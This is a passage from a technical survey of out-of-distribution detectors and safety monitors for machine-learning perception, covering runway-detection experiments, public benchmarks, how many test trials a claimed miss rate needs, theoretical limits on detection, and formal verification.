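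If a detector is tested on whether it flags the network's wrong answers, nobody has to decide where unfamiliar data begins. In an example with CIFAR-10 photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 94 per cent on the originals to 80, 55 and 38 per cent as the researchers raised the brightness factor to 2, 3 and 4. Any brightness factor chosen as the limit of familiar data would be arbitrary, but the network's answer for each photograph can still be marked right or wrong.

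Judging a monitor only by the model's errors has a drawback for safety, however, because developers may want it to refuse inputs from outside the operating domain even when the model is right. The results also apply to only one model, so developers have to repeat the test whenever they retrain it. Reporting results for both errors and out-of-domain inputs avoids having to choose between them. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) covers 21 detection methods and 56 versions of one type of network. It reports separately how well the methods distinguish OOD images from familiar images that the model got right and from familiar images that it got wrong.

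### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues measured the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost of three monitors for the runway detector described earlier. The detector is a small version of the object-detection network YOLOv5, trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways. The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

An image counts as wrong if the network misses the runway or draws a box where there is no runway. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70 per cent of the area the two cover together, which is stricter than the usual 50 per cent. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images. The paper also reports that the network found 78.1 per cent of the runways. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because every image contains exactly one runway and so at least 21.9 per cent of the images should be wrong.

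The three monitors check different things:

- The domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and orientation against the specified landing cone.
- The input monitor checks brightness, saturation, entropy and edge content.
- The model monitor applies the box method, with boxes built only from correct detections, a step that raised the average detection rate for errors from 75 to 77 per cent in the experiments by Guérin and colleagues.

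The table's first three columns of figures come from the paper, and the last two are calculated from them. All figures are percentages of the 2,212 images, except those in the last column, which are percentages of the accepted images only.

| Monitors | Wrong and rejected (safety gain) | Wrong and accepted (residual hazard) | Right and rejected (availability cost) | Accepted | Error rate among accepted |
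|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 100 | 20.2 |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 79.5 | 19.6 |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 80.9 | 19.9 |
| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 89.4 | 18.1 |
| Domain and input | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 65.1 | 19.5 |
| Domain and model | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 72.3 | 17.6 |
| Input and model | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 72.7 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 59.2 | 17.7 |

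Together, the monitors roughly halve the share of images that the system accepts despite the network being wrong about them, from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent of all images. But they also reject images that the network got right, amounting to 31.1 per cent of all images, so the system accepts only 59.2 per cent. The network is still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the accepted images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced the share wrongly accepted to 12.0 per cent. Most of the reduction therefore comes from rejecting so many images, and only 1.5 percentage points from choosing which ones to reject.

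The model monitor was the most selective. The network was wrong on 38 per cent of the images this monitor rejected, compared with 22 per cent for the domain monitor and 21 per cent for the input monitor. The input monitor rejected only about five more of the images the network got wrong than random choice would have. Adding it to the other two monitors rejected a further 13 per cent of all images without reducing the error rate among the rest.

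Dario and colleagues regard the monitors as complementary because their combined safety gain, 9.7 per cent, is close to the sum of their separate gains, 12.7 per cent. This shows that the monitors reject largely different images, but not that they are good at finding errors. If each monitor had rejected the same number of images at random, independently of the others, the combined gain would have been 85 per cent of the sum of the separate gains, compared with the actual 76 per cent.

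About half of the lost availability should not count against the system. The domain monitor rejected 20.5 per cent of the images because they lay outside the landing cone, and it was right to do so even where the network had found the runway. However, the result is hardly better inside the cone, where the input and model monitors rejected a quarter of the images and reduced the error rate from 19.6 to 17.7 per cent. The paper describes the availability as insufficient for safety-critical use.

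### The same monitors on degraded images

In a second experiment, the team degraded the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The position data stayed the same, so the domain monitor could not detect the change, and the team tested only the other two monitors. The table shows results for five of the fifteen cases, as percentages of all images.

| Degradation | Wrong without a monitor | Input monitor: wrong and accepted | Input monitor: right and rejected | Model monitor: wrong and accepted | Model monitor: right and rejected |
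|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 28.0 | 11.4 |
| Severe Gaussian noise | 81.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 76.9 | 8.5 |
| Severe fog | 29.3 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 21.3 | 9.0 |
| Mild defocus | 24.6 | 17.3 | 26.7 | 19.2 | 8.2 |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

On mild Gaussian noise, the input monitor leaves no residual hazard because it rejects 99.8 per cent of the images. The network was right on about two thirds of these images, so most of the rejected outputs were correct, and a slightly noisy camera would make the system unusable. Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable because such degradations are rare. This is reasonable for a passing cloud of spray, but less so for a camera that produces some noise on every evening flight.

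The monitor also rejects every image with severe noise, but the availability cost is much lower, at 18.4 per cent, only because the network produces fewer correct results for the monitor to reject. Residual hazard and availability cost are therefore hard to interpret without the model's error rate and the share of inputs that the monitor accepts.

Medium frosted-glass blur causes the opposite problem. The input monitor rejects 19.4 per cent of these images, about the same share as in the undegraded set. The error rate among the accepted images is 40.6 per cent, slightly higher than without a monitor.

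The model monitor does worst on images with severe noise. The network is wrong on 82 per cent of these images, but on only 36 per cent of those that the monitor rejects. A likely reason is that the network often reports no runway in a very noisy image, so the box method has nothing to check.

### Testing the whole system

Scoring a detector on each image separately does not measure what the system does after an alarm. Guerin and colleagues tested a simulated car that uses a network to detect pedestrians. In each of 53 runs, a person stepped out from between parked cars while the team disturbed the camera image, for example with smoke, rain or missing pixels. A monitor checked the image contrast and whether detections were consistent from frame to frame. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

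The monitor looked good when scored on frames with detection errors. It caught about three quarters of the errors, with a safety gain of 18.7 per cent, a residual hazard of 6.0 per cent and an availability cost of 6.5 per cent. When the scoring used accidents and driving time instead, the monitor prevented only half of the accidents, which occurred in 15 per cent of runs without it. The availability cost rose to 80 per cent because a few false alarms among hundreds of frames were enough to end most journeys early. Even this test may be too favourable, because the simulated car stopped instantly and the safety score covered only collisions with the pedestrian.

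False alarms can also reduce safety directly. The same paper describes a drone that has lost its position and must choose a landing zone from a camera image. If the monitor rejects every zone, the drone opens a parachute and comes down wherever it is. The monitor removed 80 per cent of the hazard when the team judged the proposed zones separately, but only about a third when they judged the place where the drone would land, because the monitor sometimes rejected the only safe zone.

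Simulation makes such comparisons easier because testers can repeat a scenario exactly. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes studies that run the same scenarios with and without the monitor and count the accidents it prevents and the unnecessary interventions it causes. The survey also gives the example of an aircraft taxiing under the control of a learned component.

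### Near and far anomalies in public benchmarks

Most developers of detectors use public benchmarks, because few have a whole vehicle to test. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used collection of test data and software, divides unfamiliar images into near-OOD images, which show new kinds of object in a similar style to the training images, and far-OOD images, which also have an obviously different style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, pictures of other everyday objects are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD.

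The extended version by Zhang and colleagues covers 40 methods, including training methods and data augmentation. No method is best on every collection. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for a clear division by content, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD collections by how difficult they had been for detectors. The gap between near and far scores on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of the grouping.

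*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) builds three similar benchmarks from medical images and tests 24 methods on them. The familiar data are tumour cells under a microscope, video frames from gallbladder operations, and brain scans. The table compares five detectors by AUROC, with the medical figures averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | Medical, near | Medical, far |
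|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% | 53.2% | 64.0% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 48.8% | 62.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 90.2% | 71.6% | 76.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one late layer | 55.4% | 74.3% | 78.6% | 80.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 49.7% | 67.5% | 96.1% | 99.5% |

The ranking of detectors for near anomalies is almost reversed between ImageNet and medical images. The Mahalanobis distance over several layers is no better than guessing on ImageNet but by far the best on medical images, where the energy score falls to the level of guessing. A developer who used the ImageNet results to choose a detector for a hospital would have chosen badly. The same could happen with runway images, which are no closer to ImageNet than brain scans are.

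The detector's average of 96.1 per cent is due in large part to differences in equipment. Early layers of a network respond to edges and colours, which differ between microscopes and staining methods. The detector separated tumour cells almost perfectly when the tumour type, species and scanner had all changed, but did much worse when only the tumour type had changed. The average would therefore be a poor guide for a hospital looking for unfamiliar diseases with its own scanner.

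Confidence scores failed for a different reason. The network for surgical instruments gave its "grasper" class an average probability of 79 per cent on familiar images, but 94 per cent on images of robotic instruments that it had never seen but labelled as graspers. Far anomalies can also be harder to detect than near ones. On the surgical images, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 55 per cent for near anomalies and 38 per cent for far ones.

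The two benchmarks also differ on what a detector should flag. In one of their settings, Zhang and colleagues treat blurred or restyled images of known classes as acceptable, because the class is unchanged. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to recognise such changes, because a medical model may perform poorly on them. Flagging such an image can therefore count as a false alarm in one benchmark but a correct detection in the other. Engineers can decide which approach suits their own system by measuring the model's error rate on these images.

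Results for a single detector also vary widely between collections. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that, with one recent network, energy has an AUROC of 97.4 per cent on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and 77.0 per cent on SSB-hard, whose classes were chosen to resemble those in ImageNet. Some tests are now too easy to be informative. A detector that compares images with text, described in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), separates CIFAR-10 photographs from handwritten digits perfectly, but on the objects in CIFAR-100 its AUROC is 91.8 per cent and its FPR95 is 37.3 per cent.

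Other tests contain mistakes. Several older OOD collections for ImageNet include pictures of ImageNet's own classes, so a detector that correctly accepts them loses points. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces a set of 655 images taken from ImageNet's own validation data and compares it with 13 other collections. The best FPR@95 of any tested method was 65.0 per cent on the new set and 48.2 per cent on the hardest of the older, uncleaned collections. The best AUROC on the new set was 84.2 per cent, within one point of the hardest older result, so AUROC alone would have shown almost no difference.

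### Choosing test anomalies

Benchmarks can help engineers shortlist detectors, but the final test needs anomalies that the system could encounter. The three traffic signs that Hodge and colleagues use as examples suggest three sources of such anomalies: inputs from outside the domain, rare inputs inside it, and inputs that the model has failed to learn.

For the first group, engineers can record data both just beyond and far beyond each limit. For the second, they can train a trial version of the model and its detector on data that excludes a condition, such as desert runways, and then test whether the detector flags that condition. The third group consists of the model's errors on independent, correctly labelled data.

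These sources leave out inliers and many novelties. Engineers can create inliers by freezing a sensor value or changing its unit. They can look for novelties by varying conditions that are not on the list of parameters, such as air temperature in the take-off example, and checking whether the model's errors increase without the detector raising an alarm.

The anomalies in a test should differ from nominal data only in the ways the detector is meant to catch. Zhang and colleagues excluded two older collections because their images contained obvious artefacts, which made detection trivial. A similar problem could arise if all clear runway images came from a camera and all foggy ones from a simulator, because the detector might react to the simulator instead of the fog. Engineers can check this by adding clear images from the simulator. If the detector flags those too, its result on the foggy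 images is weak evidence that it detects fog.

The test should also include mild anomalies. A detector that rejects everything looks excellent on severely degraded images. Only mild anomalies, on which the model is often right, show how many correct predictions such a detector rejects.

Nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the domain. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) concludes that developers can measure a detector's false alarm rate and compare it with other detectors, but cannot obtain an absolute detection rate for out-of-scope inputs in general. It makes an exception for simple checks on known conditions. Suppose a component is approved only for Germany, half of all out-of-scope use happens abroad, and a position check recognises 99 per cent of those cases. The check then detects 49.5 per cent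 of all out-of-scope use. This figure still depends on an estimate of how often each kind of out-of-scope use occurs.

### Why tuning on the test anomalies misleads

Most detectors have settings, such as the number of neighbours or the layer that supplies the features. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work for choosing these settings with the test data, including the test anomalies, which makes the results too optimistic, partly because some settings score well by chance. For example, if 20 versions of a detector all have a true detection rate of 80 per cent and engineers test each on its own sample of 100 anomalies, the highest-scoring version will appear to detect about 87 per cent.

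A larger test would reduce this effect but not the second cause: settings that suit the fog and blur in the test may not suit ice on the lens. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose settings using a separate set of anomalies that shares no classes with the test anomalies. They point out that an earlier version of their benchmark allowed the same classes in the training and test anomalies, which turned the search for unknown objects into ordinary classification of known ones.

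The medical benchmark is less strict because Gutbrod and colleagues took the tuning images from the same near-OOD collections as the test images, although they kept the two sets separate. The winning Mahalanobis detector also used examples of anomalies to set each layer's weight. Its score measures how well it detects kinds of change that its developers have already seen, and it could perform much worse on a new kind.

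Developers can apply the same principle to types of anomaly. For example, they can tune the detector on fog and blur, freeze the threshold and all other settings, and only then test it on lens ice and sensor faults. If they change the detector after seeing the result, those anomalies become tuning data and the next test needs new ones. Hodge and colleagues call for independent testers to verify a model before deployment. If those testers also verified the detector, it would be easier to keep the final set of anomalies hidden from the developers.

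### How many trials a miss rate needs

A detector that catches all 20 anomalies in a test may still miss one in ten in general. A detector with miss rate r catches all of n independent test anomalies with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so engineers need about 3/r trials without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below r. For a miss rate below 1 per cent, they need 299 trials, or more if the detector misses any.

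| Miss rate to support, at 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 trials | 46 trials | 61 trials |
| Below 1% | 299 trials | 473 trials | 628 trials |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 trials | about 4,740 trials | about 6,290 trials |

Engineers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they plan 299 trials, find one miss and then continue to 473, the detector has had two chances to pass, so the confidence is below 95 per cent.

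The trials must also be independent and, as in calibration, frames from one approach are not. The 2,212 runway images show only 79 runways, an average of 28 images each. If a detector caught every error in such a set, and images of the same runway always gave the same result, the test would support a miss rate below 3.7 per cent instead of 0.14 per cent. Degrading the same images in fifteen ways tests more conditions but adds no runways.

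For a system in operation, it makes sense to count each encounter with an anomaly as one trial, and to count it as a success only if the alarm comes early enough for the response to work.

Each type of anomaly needs its own trials. If 290 of 300 trials involve fog and ten involve ice on the lens, a detector that catches all 300 supports a claim of a miss rate below 1 per cent for that mixture, but only below 26 per cent for ice. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent for each of ten types would require about 3,000 trials. Few developers can collect 300 independent flights with an iced lens, so most will have to rely partly on laboratory tests or simulation, checked against at least some recordings of real ice.

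## How far a detector can bound behaviour on unseen inputs

Laboratory tests and simulations can include only anomalies that someone has thought of, such as ice on a lens, but a general safety claim also has to cover unforeseen conditions. To judge whether a detector can support such a claim, engineers have to consider how often unforeseen conditions occur, how often the model then fails, and how many of those failures the detector misses.

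### The risk as a sum over kinds of input

Engineers can divide the inputs into kinds and add up the undetected errors from each:

R = Σ_k λ_k × e_k × m_k

Here λ_k is the number of times per hour that the system encounters kind k, e_k is the share of these encounters in which the model is wrong, and m_k is the share of these errors that the detector misses. The table gives a hypothetical example.

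| Kind of input | Encounters | Model wrong | Errors missed | Undetected errors per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 1 per hour | 0.01% | 50% | 50 |
| Fog, outside the domain | 1 per 100 hours | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Unforeseen conditions | 1 per 10,000 hours | 50% | 20% | 10 |

Familiar conditions are so common that they contribute most of the risk, even though the model is almost always right in them. Halving the miss rate for familiar conditions would prevent 25 of the 70 undetected errors, compared with 5 for unforeseen conditions.

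The sum doesn't include harm from false alarms or the fallback. It also assumes that every error belongs to some kind of input. Dario and colleagues point out that some failures come from faults with no counterpart in the input, such as physical faults. For example, a memory error in the onboard computer can corrupt the output for an ordinary image. Engineers have to add a separate term for such faults.

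### What a strict target requires

Suppose a system meets unforeseen conditions once in 10,000 hours and the model is wrong in half of them. The target is at most one harmful error in 10 million hours, the same order of magnitude as certification guidance for large aeroplanes sets for hazardous failures. If every undetected error is harmful and other conditions add no risk, the miss rate must satisfy

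m ≤ 10⁻⁷ / (10⁻⁴ × 0.5) = 0.002

The detector may therefore miss at most 0.2 per cent of the errors. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers need about 1,500 independent unforeseen events in which the model errs, and the detector must catch every one. Since the model is right in half of unforeseen events, testers need about 3,000 events in all.

Events this rare would take 30 million hours of operation to occur. Testers could demonstrate the target directly by operating the system for that long without a harmful error, so splitting the risk into factors saves no time if they wait for the events to happen. It saves time only if they can create the events faster, which requires thinking of them first.

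One way to address this is to withhold known conditions from training, as described earlier, and count each kind of condition as one trial. If engineers withhold 50 kinds in turn and the detector catches them all, the result supports a miss rate below about 6 per cent for a further kind drawn from the same population. But engineers can only list conditions they foresee, so unforeseen conditions may not belong to that population.

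The assumed frequency of unforeseen conditions also needs evidence. An operator who has flown 30,000 hours without seeing one can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that they occur less than once in 10,000 hours, but only if someone would have noticed any that occurred. Hodge and colleagues observe that traditional safety assurance requires most of the safety knowledge in advance, and this knowledge is missing for unforeseen conditions.

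### No detector works against every alternative

A miss rate always refers to a particular distribution of anomalies. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no detector that tests inputs one at a time can beat chance against every such distribution, even when given the exact nominal distribution.

The proof uses the fact that many inputs have the same score. Let P be the nominal distribution. An alternative distribution Q can produce each score as often as P does, but distribute the probability differently among the inputs with that score. Any threshold then flags the same proportion of inputs from both distributions, so a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent misses 99.9 per cent of the inputs from Q.

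Suppose, for example, that a camera's 1,000 ordinary images are equally probable and the camera freezes on one of them. The repeated image has the same probability p(x) as any other, so a detector that uses p(x) cannot distinguish it from the others. A detector that compares successive frames would find the fault at once. But a sequence of 25 frames is itself a single, larger input, so the theorem also applies to detectors that take such sequences as input.

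The theorem concerns where inputs come from, not whether the model handles them correctly. If Q only changes how often familiar inputs occur, and the model is right on all of them, missing the change causes no errors. But if the detector accepts even one input that the model gets wrong, a distribution concentrated on that input produces an undetected error every time. A bound on errors that holds for every distribution therefore requires the model to be right on every input the detector accepts.

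Overlap between nominal and foreign data also limits a detector, because no test can then separate the two perfectly. Suppose nominal and foreign readings are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 gives a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent but misses 86 per cent of foreign readings. No other score would do better at that false alarm rate, even with full knowledge of both distributions.

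Density models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assign higher density to images of house numbers. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute this to small errors in the estimated density rather than to overlap between the two distributions, because nobody would expect even a very large sample of animals and vehicles to include a house number. If they are right, better density models could solve such cases, but not the general problem.

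### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Developers don't need protection against every conceivable distribution, so it is more useful to ask which restrictions on the distributions are enough. Fang, Li and colleagues studied this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which deals with how much data a learner needs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the work.

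They consider a set of cases, each of which combines a nominal distribution with a foreign one. The learning algorithm A receives n nominal examples S and no foreign ones. Detection is learnable if, for every case D in the set,

E[R_D(A(S)) − inf_h R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n)

where ε(n) falls to zero as n grows. R_D is the average loss from false alarms, misses and wrong classifications, and inf_h R_D(h) is the lowest loss that any of the available rules h can achieve. Learnability therefore means coming close to the best available rule, which is a perfect one only if the two distributions do not overlap and the available rules include one that separates them.

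If a detector must handle all possible cases, detection is not learnable. It can remain unlearnable even when nominal and foreign data never overlap. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 256⁷⁸⁶⁴³² possible versions. But a learner that relies on finiteness alone may have to train on nearly every possible nominal image, so the result gives no practical guarantee.

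Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, explain why a detector may not learn to separate nominal from foreign inputs even when the two don't overlap. Suppose nominal readings can take any value between 0 and 1 except one, and all foreign readings have that one value. A finite sample can't reveal which value is missing. They prove that if a share α of the inputs is foreign, no learning rule can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) in all cases without overlap. For α = 10 per cent this is 9 per cent, only one percentage point below the error rate of a rule that accepts every input.

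This example also disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper that detection is learnable whenever a class simple enough for ordinary supervised learning contains a perfect rule. Garov and Chaudhuri then identify assumptions that do help. The table assumes that nominal and foreign data do not overlap.

| Additional knowledge about the data | What a learner can achieve |
|---|---|
| None | No general guarantee |
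| A minimum gap between nominal and foreign data | Any desired accuracy, but with no sample size fixed in advance |
| A minimum gap and a maximum size of the nominal region | Any desired accuracy with a known sample size |
| A limit on how abruptly the density of nominal or foreign data can change | The same as for a minimum gap, including the benefit of a maximum size |
| A convex nominal region, with two or more parameters | No general guarantee |
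| A convex nominal region and a nominal distribution with a density | Any desired accuracy, but with no sample size fixed in advance |

When the gap τ is known, the algorithm accepts an input only if it lies within distance τ of a training example. No foreign input can be that close, so the miss rate is zero even with little training data. The false alarm rate falls with more data, because the accepted balls around the examples gradually cover the nominal region.

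Covering the nominal region can take an enormous number of examples. Suppose the region fills the whole box defined by the parameter ranges, and the gap is a tenth of each range. A comparison of volumes shows that at least 32 examples are needed for two parameters, about 190,000 for six and about 170 trillion for fourteen. Real flight data usually fills far less of the box, which reduces these numbers, but developers would have to show by how much.

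The assumption of a gap between acceptable and unacceptable inputs is harder to justify. A Chinese traffic sign may differ clearly from every European one, but fog thickens gradually, so no gap separates the last acceptable image from the first unacceptable one.

Fang and colleagues also consider the case where developers work with only a few fixed training distributions. If inputs are bounded, detection is then learnable exactly when a single rule can come close to the best result on nominal data and on every permitted foreign distribution at once. Developers can check this condition only if they know which foreign distributions to permit. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

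A related limit applies to detectors that reset their own threshold, as described in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Suppose high scores become more common in recent, unlabelled data. Either the nominal data has drifted, or a share π of the inputs is foreign and scores above the old threshold. The scores can look exactly the same in both cases. A procedure that keeps the false alarm rate at α in the first case can't guarantee to flag more than

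κ = α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the foreign inputs in the second. With α = 1 per cent and π = 10 per cent, κ is about 9 per cent, whereas the old threshold would have flagged all of them. To do better, engineers need labels or another source of information.

### Whether common detectors answer the right question

The mathematical limits apply even to ideal detectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the detectors that developers use because they don't directly measure whether an input comes from another distribution. A feature distance measures whether the input produces unusual features in the network, and a confidence score measures whether the network is unsure which known class to choose.

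Training does not push a classifier to learn features that it doesn't need for its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from images of the training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7 per cent.

To estimate how much information the features contain, researchers in one study trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and foreign images. An ordinary detector can't do this because it has no foreign examples. Even with features from a large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a difficult collection. A nonlinear classifier might extract more from the same features, so the researchers overstate the result when they call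 this shortfall irreducible. Ordinary detectors still did worse than the linear classifier.

Part of the difference comes from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used foreign examples to choose the number of feature directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by over 10 percentage points on average. However, directions chosen for one foreign collection made detection worse on others. Optimising a detector for fog may therefore make it worse at detecting unfamiliar objects.

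Confidence scores have a different weakness in that they often fail to flag foreign inputs. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, they missed more than 60 per cent of foreign images on average at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. For a language model that judges how two sentences relate, the miss rate was over 95 per cent on one foreign collection, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have classified many of its sentence pairs correctly, and accepting those would not have been a safety failure.

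The usual improvements don't remove the problem. An ensemble's disagreement reflects uncertainty about the model's parameters, which shrinks as nominal training data grows, but foreign inputs can still occur. A more accurate density model doesn't necessarily detect them better. In the earlier example with means of 0 and 2, scoring readings by the correct nominal density gives an AUROC of about 86 per cent. A model that places the nominal mean far below zero fits the data poorly but gives 92 per cent, the best possible result, because it ranks higher readings as more anomalous.

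The criticism matters most for safety when the model is wrong with high confidence. If the network classifies a dog as a cat with high confidence, its confidence score gives no warning of the error.

### Novelties have the same score as nominal data

A novelty in the aviation sense sometimes differs from nominal data only in an unlisted parameter z, such as air temperature. A detector that computes its score s(x) from the listed parameters x gives (x, z₁) and (x, z₂) the same score, even if z₁ is a normal temperature and z₂ an extreme one. If the listed values occur equally often at both temperatures, the detector flags novelties at the same rate as nominal inputs, which is its false alarm rate. This is a practical case of the theorem by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, because the novelties and the nominal data differ only among situations with the same score.

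Measuring another quantity can help where more training data or a better formula for s(x) can't. Aircraft already record many quantities that a given model doesn't use, and a detector could check those too. It would then raise an alarm if the air temperature were far outside the range in the training records, even if nobody had listed temperature as relevant. It would also raise more false alarms, since unusual values of unused quantities usually don't affect the model.

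Sometimes the missing parameter is also correlated with the listed ones. For example, hot days may be more common at certain airports, or heat haze may blur the camera image. Such correlations can help a detector, but engineers can't rely on them for a parameter they haven't identified. Kaakai and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake, in which data looks like an outlier only because the domain lacks a parameter that would have shown it to be nominal. A detector then raises alarms for conditions the system should handle.

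### Shared failures

In the risk sum, the miss rate covers only inputs on which the model is wrong, so it can be much higher than the detector's average miss rate. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with a rare condition, the model makes 10 errors and the detector misses 10 inputs. If the two failures are independent, an undetected error occurs about once in 10,000 encounters. If the same cause makes all 10 coincide, undetected errors are 100 times as frequent.

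A detector that uses the model's own features can miss the model's errors. If a traffic cone has the same features as a helicopter, the classifier can mistake it for one and the distance score won't flag it. Adding a confidence score doesn't solve this, because the network calculates its outputs from the same features. Li and colleagues tested such combinations and found no consistent advantage over the separate scores. A separate network trained on the same data can still fail on inputs the data doesn't cover, and two networks that use one camera can both fail when the lens freezes over.

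### Inputs designed to pass both model and detector

Attackers can exploit these weaknesses. Dario and colleagues list crafted inputs, which contain changes that people may not notice, as a known cause of errors on data that otherwise resembles the training set. Attackers who know about the detector can look for inputs that pass it and still mislead the model.

A low average miss rate offers little protection against an attacker. A detector that stops 99.8 per cent of accidental errors may stop none of the attacks, because the attacker chooses inputs from the remaining 0.2 per cent. The frequency λ in the risk sum also depends on the attacker's intentions rather than on natural conditions such as the weather. Tests with existing attacks can't show that the detector will stop new ones, which can be designed to evade it. Protection therefore has to include access control, sensors that are hard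 to manipulate at the same time, and limits on what the system may do in response to a single input.

### Restricting the alternatives

Developers can reply that no real system faces every possible distribution, and can make this precise by assuming a limit on how much the mixture of inputs changes. If no kind of input becomes more than c times as common in operation as in the test distribution, the rate of undetected errors can rise by at most a factor of c. For c = 10, a rate of 0.01 per cent in the test becomes at most 0.1 per cent in operation.

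Operating rules can help enforce such a limit, for example by allowing flights only at named airports and in daylight. However, the limit excludes any input that could never have appeared in the test. In the earlier example with one night picture per 2,000 images, switching to night-only operation gives c = 2,000, so even a rate of 0.05 per cent produces a useless bound of 100 per cent.

Developers can also train the model on examples of foreign data. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". The network assigned bottles and cans to that class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. The approach works for foreign data similar to the examples, so it suits a known list of hazards. Another method, which trains the model to be uncertain about foreign examples,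 reduced accuracy by over 10 per cent on altered images of known classes, so protecting a model against new objects can make it less robust to changes in familiar ones.

### Adding independent sensors

A second sensor can reveal differences that the first one doesn't record, and it makes shared failures less likely. If two detectors miss errors independently, their miss rates multiply. Together they can meet the limit of 0.2 per cent if each misses no more than about 4.5 per cent. Each detector then needs only about 66 trials without a miss, instead of 1,500.

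This saving holds only if the two detectors fail independently. If a common cause disables both in 1 per cent of events, their joint miss rate is at least 1 per cent, five times the limit. A test with 66 events has about an even chance of including no such event. Engineers therefore have to use the design to argue that the detectors fail independently, for instance by showing that the sensors use different physical principles, power supplies and software.

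The evidence comes from small demonstrations. The German air-taxi monitor described earlier checked satellite position and other flight data on a small uncrewed aircraft. In the runway study, Dario and colleagues assume that satellite navigation and inertial sensors supply the aircraft's position and orientation. But their experiment took these values from the records of synthetic images, so it didn't test sensor errors or common-cause failures.

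### Looking for model errors

Engineers can also design the detector to flag the model's errors, so that they don't have to define every foreign distribution. This approach assumes that future errors will resemble known ones in the features or outputs that the detector observes, which is likely to be false in unforeseen conditions.

In the 2026 runway study, all three monitors together missed about half of the images on which the small detection network was wrong, more than 250 times the 0.2 per cent target in the hypothetical case. The comparison is rough because most of the images showed ordinary conditions, but the study does not support a claim near that target.

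### Verifying the model inside an enforced region

A detector gives a much stronger bound if developers can choose a region A of inputs, prove that the model's output is acceptable for every input in A, and make the detector reject every input outside A. The system then never passes on an unacceptable output, whatever the distribution of inputs. The theorem about alternative distributions does not rule this out, because the detector only has to check whether an input is in A, not which distribution it came from.

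Formal verification can provide the proof. Take a neuron that calculates max(0, 2a − b), where a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1. Its output lies between 1 and 4 for all of the infinitely many inputs in this region. A verification tool passes such intervals through the network layer by layer. The calculated intervals are often wider than the true ranges, so the tool may have to split the region into smaller parts and repeat the calculation for each. The number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of input variables.

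In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks for an airborne collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. In 2021, Damour and colleagues described a hybrid design for the same task that combines neural networks with a safety net based on the original tables of advice. Collision avoidance suits this approach because the tables define the correct answer and there are few inputs. In 2026, Werner and colleagues' study of PYCASX still used networks of this kind as a test case for aviation methods.

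Where no table exists, developers can sometimes use a limit on how fast the correct answer changes. Suppose a weight estimator is accurate to 20 kg at every tested point. Its estimate changes by at most 300 kg per unit of scaled distance, and the correct weight by at most 200 kg. If the detector rejects inputs more than 0.1 units from the nearest tested point, the error on any accepted input is at most

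20 + (300 + 200) × 0.1 = 70 kg

This turns a nearest-neighbour distance into a bound on behaviour for unseen inputs. It requires distances between the inputs themselves, because two different inputs can have the same internal features. It also needs as many tested points as the method for a known gap. That could mean trillions of points for fourteen parameters, and the helicopter weight estimator has 350 inputs.

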